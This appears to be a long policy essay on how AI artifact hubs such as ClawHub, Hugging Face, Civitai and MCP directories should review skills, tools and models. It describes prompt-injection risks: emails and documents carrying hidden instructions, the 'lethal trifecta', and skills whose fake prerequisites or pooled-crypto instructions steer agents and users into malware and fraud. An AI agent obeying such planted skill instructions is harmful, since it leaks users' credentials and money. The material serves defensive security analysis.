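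Cost is a strong objection to reviewing everything thoroughly, but not to scanning it. Automated checks of all 755,297 GPTs that Shen and colleagues collected would cost about $9,700 at the price of Rodriguez and colleagues' test. A five-minute human check of each would cost about $940,000 in wages, which a large company could afford. A human review at $500 each, the price in the earlier example, would cost about $378 million in total, nearly all of it for GPTs that hardly anyone uses. Anyone who wants the host to review everything therefore has to accept either that most reviews will be shallow or that a person will see only the suspicious artifacts.

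Supporters can answer that even a shallow check discourages attackers. In 2025, Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrollments for suspected fraud and terminated about 193,000 developer accounts. Some of the people behind them probably tried again under other names, but each attempt takes time and may require another false identity.

### Arbitrary refusals

Requiring approval for everything public lets a host refuse any artifact. Apple's guidelines prohibit content that is "over the line" and define that line by quoting a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". OpenAI reserves the right to reject or remove any plugin "at any time and for any reason without notice". With rules this broad, a developer can spend months on an artifact without knowing whether the host will allow it. An audience threshold for review would limit this harm, because a host could refuse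 only artifacts that already had users, and those users could object.

It is hard to tell from published figures how often Apple makes the wrong decision. The 387,087 submissions it approved after rejecting them could be apps that developers fixed or apps that Apple should have approved the first time. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 of the apps, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of the appeals concern apps it removed for illegality or fraud, but Apple also decides the appeals. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* covers a separate procedure under EU law, which received only 48 complaints in the year to July 2025. Few developers may have had a grievance, or few may have known about the procedure or expected it to help.

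The best reply is to make the universal check narrower. Apple already does this for apps that developers distribute outside its store in the EU and Japan. These apps must pass a review called notarization, which applies only some of the store's guidelines, including those on physical harm, data security and hidden features, and leaves out most of the rules on offensive content. An AI host could likewise refuse publication only for specific dangers, such as stealing credentials or concealing where data goes, and consider quality and taste only when deciding what to promote.

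### False reassurance

People may take less care with an artifact because the host has approved it. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) points out that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple's reviewers. A user who knows nobody has checked a skill might read its instructions or run it on a spare machine, but few will do that with a skill from an official directory.

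This can cancel out much of the benefit. Suppose, as before, that 5% of submitted artifacts are harmful and the review stops 60% of them, so about 2% of those in the store are harmful. If the approval leads people to install about two and a half times as many artifacts, they will install about as many harmful ones as they would have without review. They may still be better off, because they will also have more useful tools.

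A threshold has a similar problem, because users may assume that a store has checked everything when it has checked only the popular items. Under either rule, the host can reduce the risk by showing on each listing which checks the artifact passed and when. A label such as "Automated scan, December 2026; no human review" would give a cautious user a reason to keep a new skill away from their email.

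## The view that checks should follow what an artifact can do

Given a skill that reads passwords and one that formats footnotes, supporters of capability-based checks would spend nearly all their review time on the first. A host that reviews everything public, or everything popular, may spend as much time on the second. A style guide that tells an agent to write "percent" instead of "%" is harmless even with a million users, but a skill that can read a company's cloud credentials and send data to an outside server is dangerous with only ten, because one stolen credential can expose every customer record the company holds.

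In the break-even formula, capability limits L, the loss to each injured user. If a bad style guide can waste at most $1 of someone's time, the $500 review from the earlier example breaks even at about 830,000 users, compared with 42 for the artifact that could make payments. A host can also judge an artifact's capability when a builder submits it, but can only guess how large its audience will be.

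An artifact's capabilities matter even when its builder is honest. An email assistant can misread a request and delete the wrong folder, or obey an instruction that an attacker hid in an incoming message. Reviewers who look only for malicious builders would approve the assistant.

### What 6,309 skills could do

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, to find out how common such access is. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in most cases, read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do. Simple pattern checks looked for signs such as hard-coded passwords and invisible characters. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded their activity. For most skills, a model from another company judged the recording.

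Each skill received two scores. The threat score measured signs of malicious intent, and a high enough score made the verdict "suspicious" or "malicious". The exposure score, from 0 to 10, measured how serious the consequences of the skill's access could be, whatever its builder intended. It accounted for features such as autonomy and memory, and a score of 7 or more meant high or critical exposure.

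Earlier researchers had mostly run only skills that already looked suspicious. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran 4,287 of their 98,380 skills. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all of theirs, so they could look for powerful skills among those that seemed innocent.

Seven in ten listings had at least one elevated capability. Half could access a shell, which lets a program run almost any command on the computer. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. Only 338 listings, or 5.4%, received a verdict of suspicious or malicious.

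| Exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious or malicious | Share suspicious or malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 2% |
| High | 745 | 127 | 15% |
| Critical | 561 | 188 | 25% |

Among skills with high or critical exposure, a host that checked only for malice would pass 1,306, four times as many as it would stop. Many of these probably deserve to pass, since a skill that deploys a website, for example, needs credentials and a network connection. The study measured what could go wrong, not how many users were harmed.

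The table also suggests that knowing what a skill can do helps reviewers find malicious ones. If people reviewed only the skills with high or critical exposure, they would read 26% of the listings and see 93% of the suspicious and malicious ones. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the same model often rated both intent and exposure from the same files.

The researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2%. But if the sample was typical, only about 30 of those skills had high or critical exposure, so the miss rate among those powerful skills could be as high as 9%.

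The malicious verdicts are less certain. Human review of them was incomplete, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which professional testers also use. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company evaluated it.

The sample also left out the most popular skills and those that nobody used, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. The percentages therefore describe only these 6,309 skills, not either marketplace as a whole. Within the sample, more popular skills tended to have somewhat greater exposure.

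### Why a skill's declared permissions restrict nothing

A host could try to learn what a skill can do from the permissions its author declares. This works fairly well on a phone, where an app that hasn't asked for the microphone can't use it. The nearest equivalent in a skill is an optional field called `allowed-tools`, which Agent Skills' *Specification* describes as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run".

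According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill can list pre-approved tools, which Claude can use without asking the user during the turn that invokes the skill, but "every tool remains callable". Suppose a skill lists only a file-reading tool, but its instructions also tell the agent to run a script that uploads the file. A phone would block an app from using a permission it hadn't declared, but Claude Code can still run the script, although the user's settings may make it ask first.

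Authors filled in the field in only 770 (12.7%) of the 6,061 listings whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read. Of those 770, only 22% matched their files, while 59% left out some access that their files showed, and 39% listed access they didn't appear to need; 157 listings (20%) did both.

Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and voice assistants mostly found that developers requested more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between these and skills to enforcement. App developers request plenty of permissions because an app breaks if they forget one, while a skill still works if its author does.

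For skills, listing too much is more dangerous than listing too little. If a spelling skill pre-approves every shell command, an instruction hidden in a document can make the agent run one without asking the user. A skill that lists too little misleads a reviewer, but the agent still asks the user before running commands that aren't listed.

The format also has no field for access to credentials. Authors can describe what a skill needs in a free-text note, but software can't reliably compare that note with the skill's script. The same declaration can also have different effects in different tools. Li and colleagues point out that Claude Code applies `allowed-tools`, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

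Claude Code has a separate field that removes tools while a skill is active. But this field isn't part of the shared standard, and Anthropic rejects skills that contain it when people upload them to claude.ai, so an author can't include the restriction in a single version of a skill for both Claude Code and claude.ai.

A host that wants to base its checks on capability therefore has to infer capability from the files. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or independent assessor publish a profile of each skill, with the evidence for every capability and a link to the exact version examined. They have not built or tested such a system. The alternative is to make declarations binding again, as they were for ChatGPT's 2023 plugins, which could call only the operations on their published lists. That would give up much of the flexibility that lets people write skills in ordinary language.

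### Labels that a host checks

MCP servers offer tools individually, so their developers can label each one. A *read-only* tool retrieves data and changes nothing. A *destructive* tool can do something irreversible, such as delete a file or send a message. An *open-world* tool reaches the public internet or other outside parties. Web search is read-only but also open-world, so a page it returns may contain instructions from an attacker.

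The Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints. An application should assume the worst about a tool without labels. It should also distrust labels from a server it has no reason to trust, because the server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

Labels are more useful when the host checks them. OpenAI requires plugin developers to explain in writing why each label fits the tool's behavior. An explanation can't override a label, so a developer who calls a tool "functionally read-only" must correct any label that indicates otherwise. A tool needs the destructive label even if only one of its modes can cause irreversible changes.

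Every tool in Anthropic's directory of connectors, which are MCP servers for Claude, must have the applicable labels. Claude can run tools labeled read-only without asking the user each time, but it always asks before using tools labeled destructive. Anthropic rejects a tool that can both fetch and change data, so developers have to split it into separate tools with accurate labels. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels.

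The directory also excludes connectors that transfer money or other financial assets. This rule is based purely on capability, since it applies regardless of how many people use the connector.

Many AI applications make little use of the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behavior of 41 open-source applications and agent-building kits. In 39 of them, a destructive label did not affect whether the user was asked for approval. A host that verifies labels carefully may therefore do little to protect someone who connects the same server to a different application.

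### When most useful tools need access

The main objection is that a capability check may flag most of the catalog. A coding assistant that can't run commands has limited use, and people increasingly want agents to act. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) cites a study of 177,436 tools in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% of usage to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

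Broad triggers can also produce too many warnings. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found no enforced human approval in 60.7% of the pairs. If the applications asked for approval of every tool not labeled as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But users would have to approve harmless tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. These harmless tools all had something in their code or description that made them look destructive, so the increase might be smaller for ordinary tools. Still, people who see warnings before almost every action may stop reading them.

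A host can reduce the problem by looking for dangerous combinations of capabilities. The developer Simon Willison named one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads email and posts to a public website has all three. An attacker could send its user an email with hidden instructions telling the assistant to find a password and publish it.

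The table applies four possible triggers to the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined, using the invented price of $500 for a human review.

| What triggers a review | Skills selected | Share of sample | Cost of reviewing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any elevated capability | 4,431 | 70% | $2.2 million |
| High or critical exposure | 1,621 | 26% | $811,000 |
| The lethal trifecta | 628 | 10% | $314,000 |
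| Access to both credentials and the network | 397 | 6% | $199,000 |

The broadest trigger would select at least 1,250 skills with an exposure score of zero. A trigger based on the trifecta would require about a seventh as much checking and focus on skills that offer a clear way to steal data. The objection therefore works against a rule that flags every skill with a shell, but is much weaker against one that flags particular combinations of capabilities.

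However, narrow triggers can miss risks. A skill with shell access may be able to reach credentials and the network even if its files mention neither. Reading a skill's files and running it in a sandbox also reveal different problems. Of the 3,339 skills that at least one method flagged as risky, both methods flagged only 978. The sandbox missed some setup scripts that change an agent's configuration, because those skills didn't instruct the agent to run them.

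A more basic difficulty is that people use several artifacts together. One skill may read private files and another may post to the web, but neither has the full trifecta on its own. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. An attacker could also split a harmful skill into two that each pass review.

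The host can't see every combination of tools, but the application running them can. It could require approval before an agent sends anything out in a session where the agent has already read untrusted content. Some capability checks therefore have to happen while the agent is running rather than at publication.

### Artifacts without permissions to inspect

Capability checks work least well for fine-tunes and prompts. An add-on that produces watercolors and one that produces sexual images of a real person may need the same computer access, so a host that looks only at permissions would treat them alike.

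A check on a fine-tune would have to test what the fine-tune produces. For an image add-on, the tester could generate pictures from varied requests and see whether a recognizable person appears. This takes more work than reading a list of permissions, and the tester has to guess the right requests, because a publisher could train the add-on to produce a person's face only in response to an unusual word.

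A host that scans a prompt can't know what access a particular user's assistant will give it. The same problem affects text-only skills, because an agent follows their instructions using whatever access it already has. The style guide at the start of this section is harmless only if nobody has added an instruction to copy each document to an outside address. A host therefore can't safely exempt an artifact just because it contains no scripts.

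A tool can cause some harms without any unusual access. The job-screening skill from the earlier example reads only the applications it receives, so a capability check would probably rate it as low risk no matter how many employers used it.

### Combining capability with reach

A host can use both measures. Discord and Google already do this when they require a heavier check for apps that request sensitive data and pass a certain number of users. A simple version for AI artifacts could look like this:

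| | Small audience | Large audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Automated scan, then immediate publication | Scan, plus tests for errors and bias that could affect many people at once |
| **High capability** | Scan, sandbox run, identity check and data-access justification before publication; human review of the most dangerous combinations | All the checks for a small audience, plus a full human security test, repeated yearly, and close monitoring |

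A school newspaper's style guide would need only the scan. The job-screening skill would also start with the scan, then be tested on realistic applications once many employers used it. A skill that manages cloud credentials for ten people would have to pass its security checks before any of them could install it. An email assistant with 500,000 users would also need a person to try to make it leak messages.

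"High capability" should cover the dangerous combinations, irreversible actions, and payments. For fine-tunes, it should cover harmful outputs, such as realistic sexual images of identifiable people. The break-even formula can be used to set the line between small and large audiences, which can differ between the two rows.

The formula also shows why high capability alone may not justify a full human review. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 12.7% had a malicious verdict. If all those verdicts were correct, each injured user lost $20,000, and the other figures stayed the same as in the earlier example, the $500 review would break even at about 16 users. If only a tenth of the verdicts were correct, it would break even at about 160 users. At the 0.16% base rate that Liu and colleagues found among all skills, it would break even at about 1,300.

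Anthropic says it scans every submission to its connector directory and applies the same tool rules to all of them. It says it may also select connectors that seem highly useful for a slower review in which people test each tool, but it publishes no audience threshold for this selection. Anthropic warns that the resulting verification "isn't a security audit", so it would not be enough for the email assistant.

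The hardest case is a powerful artifact with very few users. A $500 review of the cloud-credentials skill would cost $50 for each of its ten users, so its builder might decide not to share it. As a cheaper alternative, the host could require the skill to run where it can reach only the company's cloud provider. The skill could still damage the company's systems, but sending stolen credentials to a stranger would be much harder.

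## The view that publication should be open and harm removed afterwards

If the burden of a review keeps the builder of the cloud-credentials skill from sharing it, the ten people who would have used it will go without it and never know. Supporters of open publication think losses like this outweigh most of the harm that prior checks prevent. They would let anyone publish at once, so the host could focus on artifacts that have caused trouble instead of guessing which ones will.

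### The case for open hubs

Open hubs are especially valuable to people whose work looks dangerous. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) give the example of Metasploit, a toolkit on GitHub that packages known computer attacks, including the one behind the global WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Professional testers use it to check whether systems are vulnerable, but a reviewer who judged it by capability alone would reject it. In 2021 GitHub removed demonstration code for an attack on Microsoft's email server software, and security researchers protested, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed at people who use its servers to deliver malware during an attack.

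Open publication also benefits hobbyists, few of whom would wait weeks for permission to share something they made in minutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites a tutorial's claim that an add-on for an image model can be trained in as little as 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

Another argument for open publication is the volume of uploads. Hugging Face, the largest general model hub, had more than 1.2 million models when Hawkins and colleagues wrote. ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill hub, was scanning thousands of newly published skill versions a day by June 2026. Reviewing 3,000 a day by hand, at half an hour each, would take nearly 190 full-time reviewers.

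This argument works against human review but not against cheap automated scans. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, agree that people can't review skills at this scale, but they think user reports are often too slow. They recommend that hubs scan every submission and hold any with critical findings until a person has checked them.

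Supporters also argue that much misuse cannot be detected until people use a tool. A reviewer can find out what a face-swapping program does but cannot tell whether someone will use it to make political satire or a fake nude of a classmate. The host can therefore either refuse the program to everyone or publish it and see what people do with it.

Finally, an artifact that one host refuses may move to another. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people rebuilt it and put copies on GitHub. GitHub removed them, but Gorwa and Veale found that several copycats still appeared to be there in the fall of 2023. A publisher might also move to a hub that ignores complaints.

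However, copying weakens later removal even more than it weakens prior review. When a host refuses a model at upload, the publisher may have the only copy, but if the host removes it after 5,000 downloads, thousands of people can upload it again.

### How Hugging Face moderates models

Hugging Face had no content policy when it faced its first well-known case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and extremism. A chatbot running on the model then posted on the board more than 30,000 times. Kilcher also uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser.

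Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Some users wanted to keep it available, and one said that "a model is a tool". It could help researchers build hate speech detectors, for example. Hugging Face's staff looked for a way to restrict the model to research, couldn't find one, and blocked access completely.

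Hugging Face published a content policy that August and extended explicit rules to models and datasets in June 2023. The policy bans malware, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. When judging an artifact, the company considers where it came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. A pre-publication review couldn't cover use, because nobody would have used the artifact yet.

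Hugging Face also has several options short of removal. It can turn off a model's demo or make the model harder to find. Publishers can add an *access gate*, which makes people accept a license and give their contact details before they download. For Llama 2, Meta supplied a list of approved email addresses. But Hugging Face doesn't normally verify the contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that such gates may be "friction theatre". A gate also doesn't stop someone from getting a copy from a person who has already passed it.

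For malware, Hugging Face relies partly on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against a large database of known threats. OpenClaw describes the method as a hash lookup, in which software computes a short fingerprint of each file and searches for it in the database. The lookup is fast and takes little computing power, but it recognizes only files that someone has already analyzed, and an attacker can give a file a new fingerprint by changing one byte.

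People can also report a model and ask Hugging Face to take it down. The results can be as arbitrary as the app store refusals that developers complain about. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, after a request of unclear origin. It cited the license of an underlying project, which prohibited "religious and political activities". GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021, but many of the projects they listed stayed accessible in Europe.

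None of this depends on how often people download a model. Gorwa and Veale identify four practices that hubs are developing (making access harder, enforcing custom licenses, adding safety features and writing policy in public), and none starts at a set number of downloads. ClawHub tells users to consider a skill's downloads and stars, but its published audit process doesn't become stricter for popular skills.

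### Civitai and models of real people

Civitai, a hub for image models that opened in late 2022, began with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied its terms of service from standard ones and that "none of us are lawyers". By mid-2023 users were complaining about the amount of pornography and about models that produced girls who looked underage. Civitai then published much more detailed rules. Gorwa and Veale think its search for investors may also have contributed to the change.

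The new rules banned "mature or suggestive" images of real people. A moderator would check new images from any model marked as representing a real person, but the site relied on uploaders to mark those models. The rules applied only to images on Civitai, not to what a model could produce on someone's own computer. A user could upload a model of an actress with a few modest sample images, and other people could download it and make whatever images they liked.

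Some of Civitai's other decisions made removal less effective. It let users offer bounties for models of specific real people. In April 2024 it advertised a private storage feature, Vault, which let users keep access to a model after Civitai deleted it. Users had already responded to the 2023 rules by saving their own copies, and one described spending an hour downloading celebrity models before they could be removed.

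In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Gorwa and Veale had already suggested that critics of a negligent hub could try to cut off its advertising and payments. The pressure on Civitai came about two and a half years after the first celebrity model appeared there.

Hawkins and colleagues measured how many such models people had shared in the meantime. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024 and found 34,439, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. For ethical reasons they didn't generate any images, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. The number of images is unknown, since a downloaded model can generate any number of them.

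The researchers examined 15,349 image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those with few downloads. They labeled about 2,080 as deepfake models, meaning models intended to depict an identifiable person. About 96% of these depicted women. Hugging Face, whose rules required consent, hosted 197 of them, while Civitai hosted nearly 1,900. The rules may explain part of the difference, but Civitai also specializes in images. Still, the 197 models on Hugging Face had about 78,000 downloads in a single month, and none of the descriptions the researchers read mentioned consent.

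An audience threshold would have missed most of this activity. The 100 most popular celebrity models on Civitai had about 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total. The average model had about 430 downloads. Some models depicted people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone like that may never learn that the model exists, so a host that waits for a complaint may never receive one.

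A hub that refuses a model also makes abuse less convenient, even if it can't prevent it, which weakens the argument that refusal is pointless because people can get a model elsewhere. Anyone with about 20 photos of a person and a suitable computer could train a model of that person. But only 2,804 accounts had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, and people downloaded those models nearly 15 million times, so many users evidently preferred a finished model.

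Banning repeat uploaders would help a little. One account uploaded 975 celebrity models, but these were under 3% of the total, and about half of the accounts uploaded only one model. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest requiring uploaders to state whether the person depicted consented.

Civitai had a better record on child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce such material and removing 5 to 10 models a month. The researchers found no model advertised for photorealistic images of children, though they could have missed a disguised one. They present this as a success for proactive enforcement, most of which seems to have happened at upload.

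### What happened on ClawHub

ClawHub tested open publication with skills, which could run commands on people's computers. The hub opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Publishing required one file of instructions, with a name and description at the top, and a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw said in its early documentation that the waiting period would slow abuse "without blocking legitimate contributors".

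The first malicious skill appeared on January 27, according to *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT. On January 31, seven accounts released 386 more, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu.

Most of the skills used the same trick. Someone looking for a tool to summarize YouTube videos would find a skill with long, professional documentation and a section headed "Prerequisites". Mac users who followed its instructions pasted a command into the terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which malware scanners couldn't open. Twenty-nine of the skills had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software.

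The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the hub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of which appeared to come from one campaign. The other six used different methods. For example, two skills for searching a prediction market worked, but each search also ran one line of code, among hundreds, that opened a connection letting the attacker control the user's computer.

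Antiy CERT dates Koi's disclosure to February 1. On February 3 the project announced that it had removed the malicious skills by hand. By February 5 Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts in the hub's history, and 60 of the packages were still available. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found 8 of their 76 confirmed malicious skills still online that day.

Those 60 packages had 14,285 downloads, or about 240 each. If the rest were equally popular, all 1,184 would have had about 280,000 downloads, which is close to the 247,000 installations Tencent reports for the campaign. Both download figures may be too high, since publishers can inflate the counts. Tencent estimates the theft at $2.3 million in cryptocurrency.

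### What ClawHub added, and what still got through

ClawHub's first new defense was a report button. The hub would automatically hide a skill after three different users reported it, according to Antiy CERT, or after more than three, according to the hub's own documentation. In practice, the rule depends on reach, because a skill with more users has more people who might report it. In the earlier example, a harmful artifact hurts 2% of its users, and 1% of those report it. At those rates, the third report would arrive, on average, after 300 people had been hurt and 15,000 had used the skill. With a four-report rule, the figures would be 400 and 20,000.

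Attackers can stay below that level by publishing many small skills, just as they can with an audience threshold. If every download of the 60 remaining packages had infected someone and 1% of the victims had reported it, the average package would have received only 2.4 reports.

Later in February, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the skill's fingerprint, a language model read the whole skill and summarized what its code did. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills judged malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and rescanned every skill daily, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes. But the scan ran after publication, so people could install a new skill before the result came back. OpenClaw also cautioned that the scan might miss a skill that did harm through ordinary written instructions.

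Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that the hub hadn't blocked. Two of them, published on May 17, used the fake prerequisite from the February campaign, and the hub's audit had passed one of these. A third hid its attack in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had publicly identified this third skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

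The other two skills involved financial schemes. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokerages, but took its recommendations from a list on the publisher's website that the publisher could change at any time. It always used links that could earn the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had many users' agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token first at the lowest price and sell when outside buyers pushed the price up.

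A careful reader could have questioned these schemes before publication, because the skills' written instructions told the agents to use the referral links and to pool the money. The schemes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that some misuse is visible only once a tool is in use. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

In June ClawHub began running its automated check before publication rather than after it. OpenClaw says an AI agent considers the results of three scanners, the skill's origin and its moderation history, then judges the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Within about five months of opening, the hub had therefore adopted the automated part of the rival view that everything public should be reviewed first. Li and colleagues still say the major skill marketplaces have no mandatory security review, which is out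 of date for ClawHub unless they mean review by a person. However, the hub's current documentation includes a "Pending" label for unfinished audits, so some releases may be visible before the check ends.

ClawHub still depends on reports and removal for whatever the gate misses. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that the hub can hide a publisher's new releases until someone reviews a problem. The hub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse. If the signs are strong enough, it automatically sends the publisher a warning with a deadline. The publisher may lose access if the next check after that deadline gives the same result. Publishers can appeal.

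### Why the totals differ

Researchers who audited ClawHub reported very different numbers of malicious skills.

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Skills on the hub at the time |
| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | All findings to date |
| Antiy CERT, February 5 | The hub's history | 1,184 | Not given | Packages, including removed ones |
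| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 5 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Cases that a person had confirmed |
| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Skills judged "likely malicious" |
| OpenClaw, June | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Latest public versions with a final malicious verdict |

Timing explains part of the difference. Koi first looked just after the mass upload, while OpenClaw counted what remained after months of bans and removals. Antiy CERT's count included packages that the hub had already deleted.

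The researchers also counted different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under another name or account separately. Antiy CERT counted packages, which may include several versions of one skill.

The standard of proof mattered at least as much. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' scanners found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), close to Koi's share, but the team reported only 76 as malicious because they hadn't had time to check the rest by hand.

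Some skills are also hard to classify. The *ClawdPwned* audit lists one skill as likely malicious that collects full credit card details and makes purchases on its own. Another auditor might consider it a badly designed shopping assistant. OpenClaw judged 25,504 skill versions suspicious but only 206 malicious, and its three scanners all flagged the same skill in 468 cases.

At Koi's first rate, the $500 review from the earlier example breaks even at about 1,700 users, compared with about 68,000 at OpenClaw's rate. A host that set its threshold in June would have been badly prepared for another wave like January's.

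### Protecting the first victims

A host that waits for reports usually learns that an artifact is harmful only after it has harmed someone. The first people to install it bear the harm that alerts the host to protect everyone else, and nothing in the process compensates them for it. Defenders of open publication propose to reduce this harm with sandboxing, fast recall and warnings.

A sandbox can keep a skill away from passwords and private files, so that the first user loses little. But Li and colleagues note that a skill doesn't have to declare what it needs, so neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough. Attackers can also avoid the sandbox. The February campaign's instructions told people to paste a command into their own terminal, where a sandbox around the agent would not have stopped it. A sandbox also would not have made money-radar's advice more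 honest.

Fast recall means disabling installed copies as well as removing the listing. Koi released Clawdex, which checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. VirusTotal (2026) describes VT-sentinel, which watches an agent's folders and can quarantine files known to be harmful. Both tools help only people who install them. Some of the February skills also set up a scheduled task that kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. Removing a skill also doesn't undo the theft of a password, which is why Antiy CERT told users to change all the credentials connected to their agent.

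Warnings are the least burdensome measure and leave the choice to the user. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes labels on each listing, including "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious", and a separate rating of how much power the skill has. A cautious user might accept a "Review" label on a skill that formats notes but not on one that publishes to a company website. Too many warnings make each one less useful, though, and in June ClawHub's system classified about 38% of skill versions as suspicious. OpenClaw also tells users that a "Pass" does not replace their own judgment.

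Open publication leaves much of the checking to users, whose resources vary widely. A company can buy software from Koi or Palo Alto Networks that controls which skills its employees install. Someone using an agent at home has to read the instructions and scripts, and the February attackers wrote 500 to 700 lines of documentation to look trustworthy. The security companies have a commercial interest in the problem and publish many of the reports on malicious skills, but ClawHub's removals support their main findings.

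A limit on how fast new accounts can publish would protect early users without requiring anyone to review individual skills. If ClawHub had allowed each account five new skills a day, hightower6eu would have needed 71 days to publish the 354 skills it released on January 31. The attacker could have opened more accounts, but each would have had to wait a week before publishing. The limit would not affect an honest developer with one or two skills.

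Warnings, sandboxes and recalls don't protect a person whose face is in someone else's fine-tune. Warnings and sandboxes protect people who install the model, and the host can't disable a model on someone else's computer. For models of real people, the host's best chance to prevent harm is at upload, when it can ask for proof of consent and refuse any model that lacks it.

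## Whether rapid spread outruns a check triggered by audience size

A check that starts when an artifact becomes popular takes time, and the artifact may go on spreading until the host decides. Suppose its audience doubles every d days, the threshold is N users and a review takes R days. When the host decides, the artifact has N × 2^(R/d) users, so the number of further people it has reached since crossing the threshold is

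N × (2^(R/d) − 1)

Suppose a skill crosses a review threshold of 10,000 users, its audience doubles every two days, and the host takes 10 days to decide. The audience doubles five times during the review, from 10,000 users to 320,000, so 310,000 more people have the skill before the host decides.

Halving the threshold to 5,000 would halve that number to 155,000, but halving the review time would cut it to about 47,000, because the skill's audience would have time to double only two and a half times. A host worried about fast-spreading artifacts therefore gains more from quicker reviews than from a lower threshold.

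Reviews are harder to do quickly when a catalog is growing fast. Pandey and colleagues cite two crawls of one skill marketplace, which found 15,082 listings in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report that the number of new skills a day was flat until mid-January 2026 and reached the hundreds by early February. Skills.sh, a public catalog run by the software company Vercel, now lists more than a million skills. If 30 skills cross the threshold each week and the host's staff can review only 20, 80 are waiting after eight weeks, and the next one to cross waits four weeks for review.

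But very few artifacts become popular. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. A host with similarly concentrated downloads could set its threshold high enough to select only a few hundred artifacts, and employ enough reviewers to decide on each within a day or two.

### How growth levels off

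A four-week wait leaves time for 14 doublings at two days each, which would turn 10,000 users into more than 160 million. Real growth slows long before that, because an artifact runs out of people who want it and newer tools attract some of them instead. One simple way to allow for this is a logistic curve, in which growth slows as the audience approaches a ceiling of K people. The audience at the time of the decision is then

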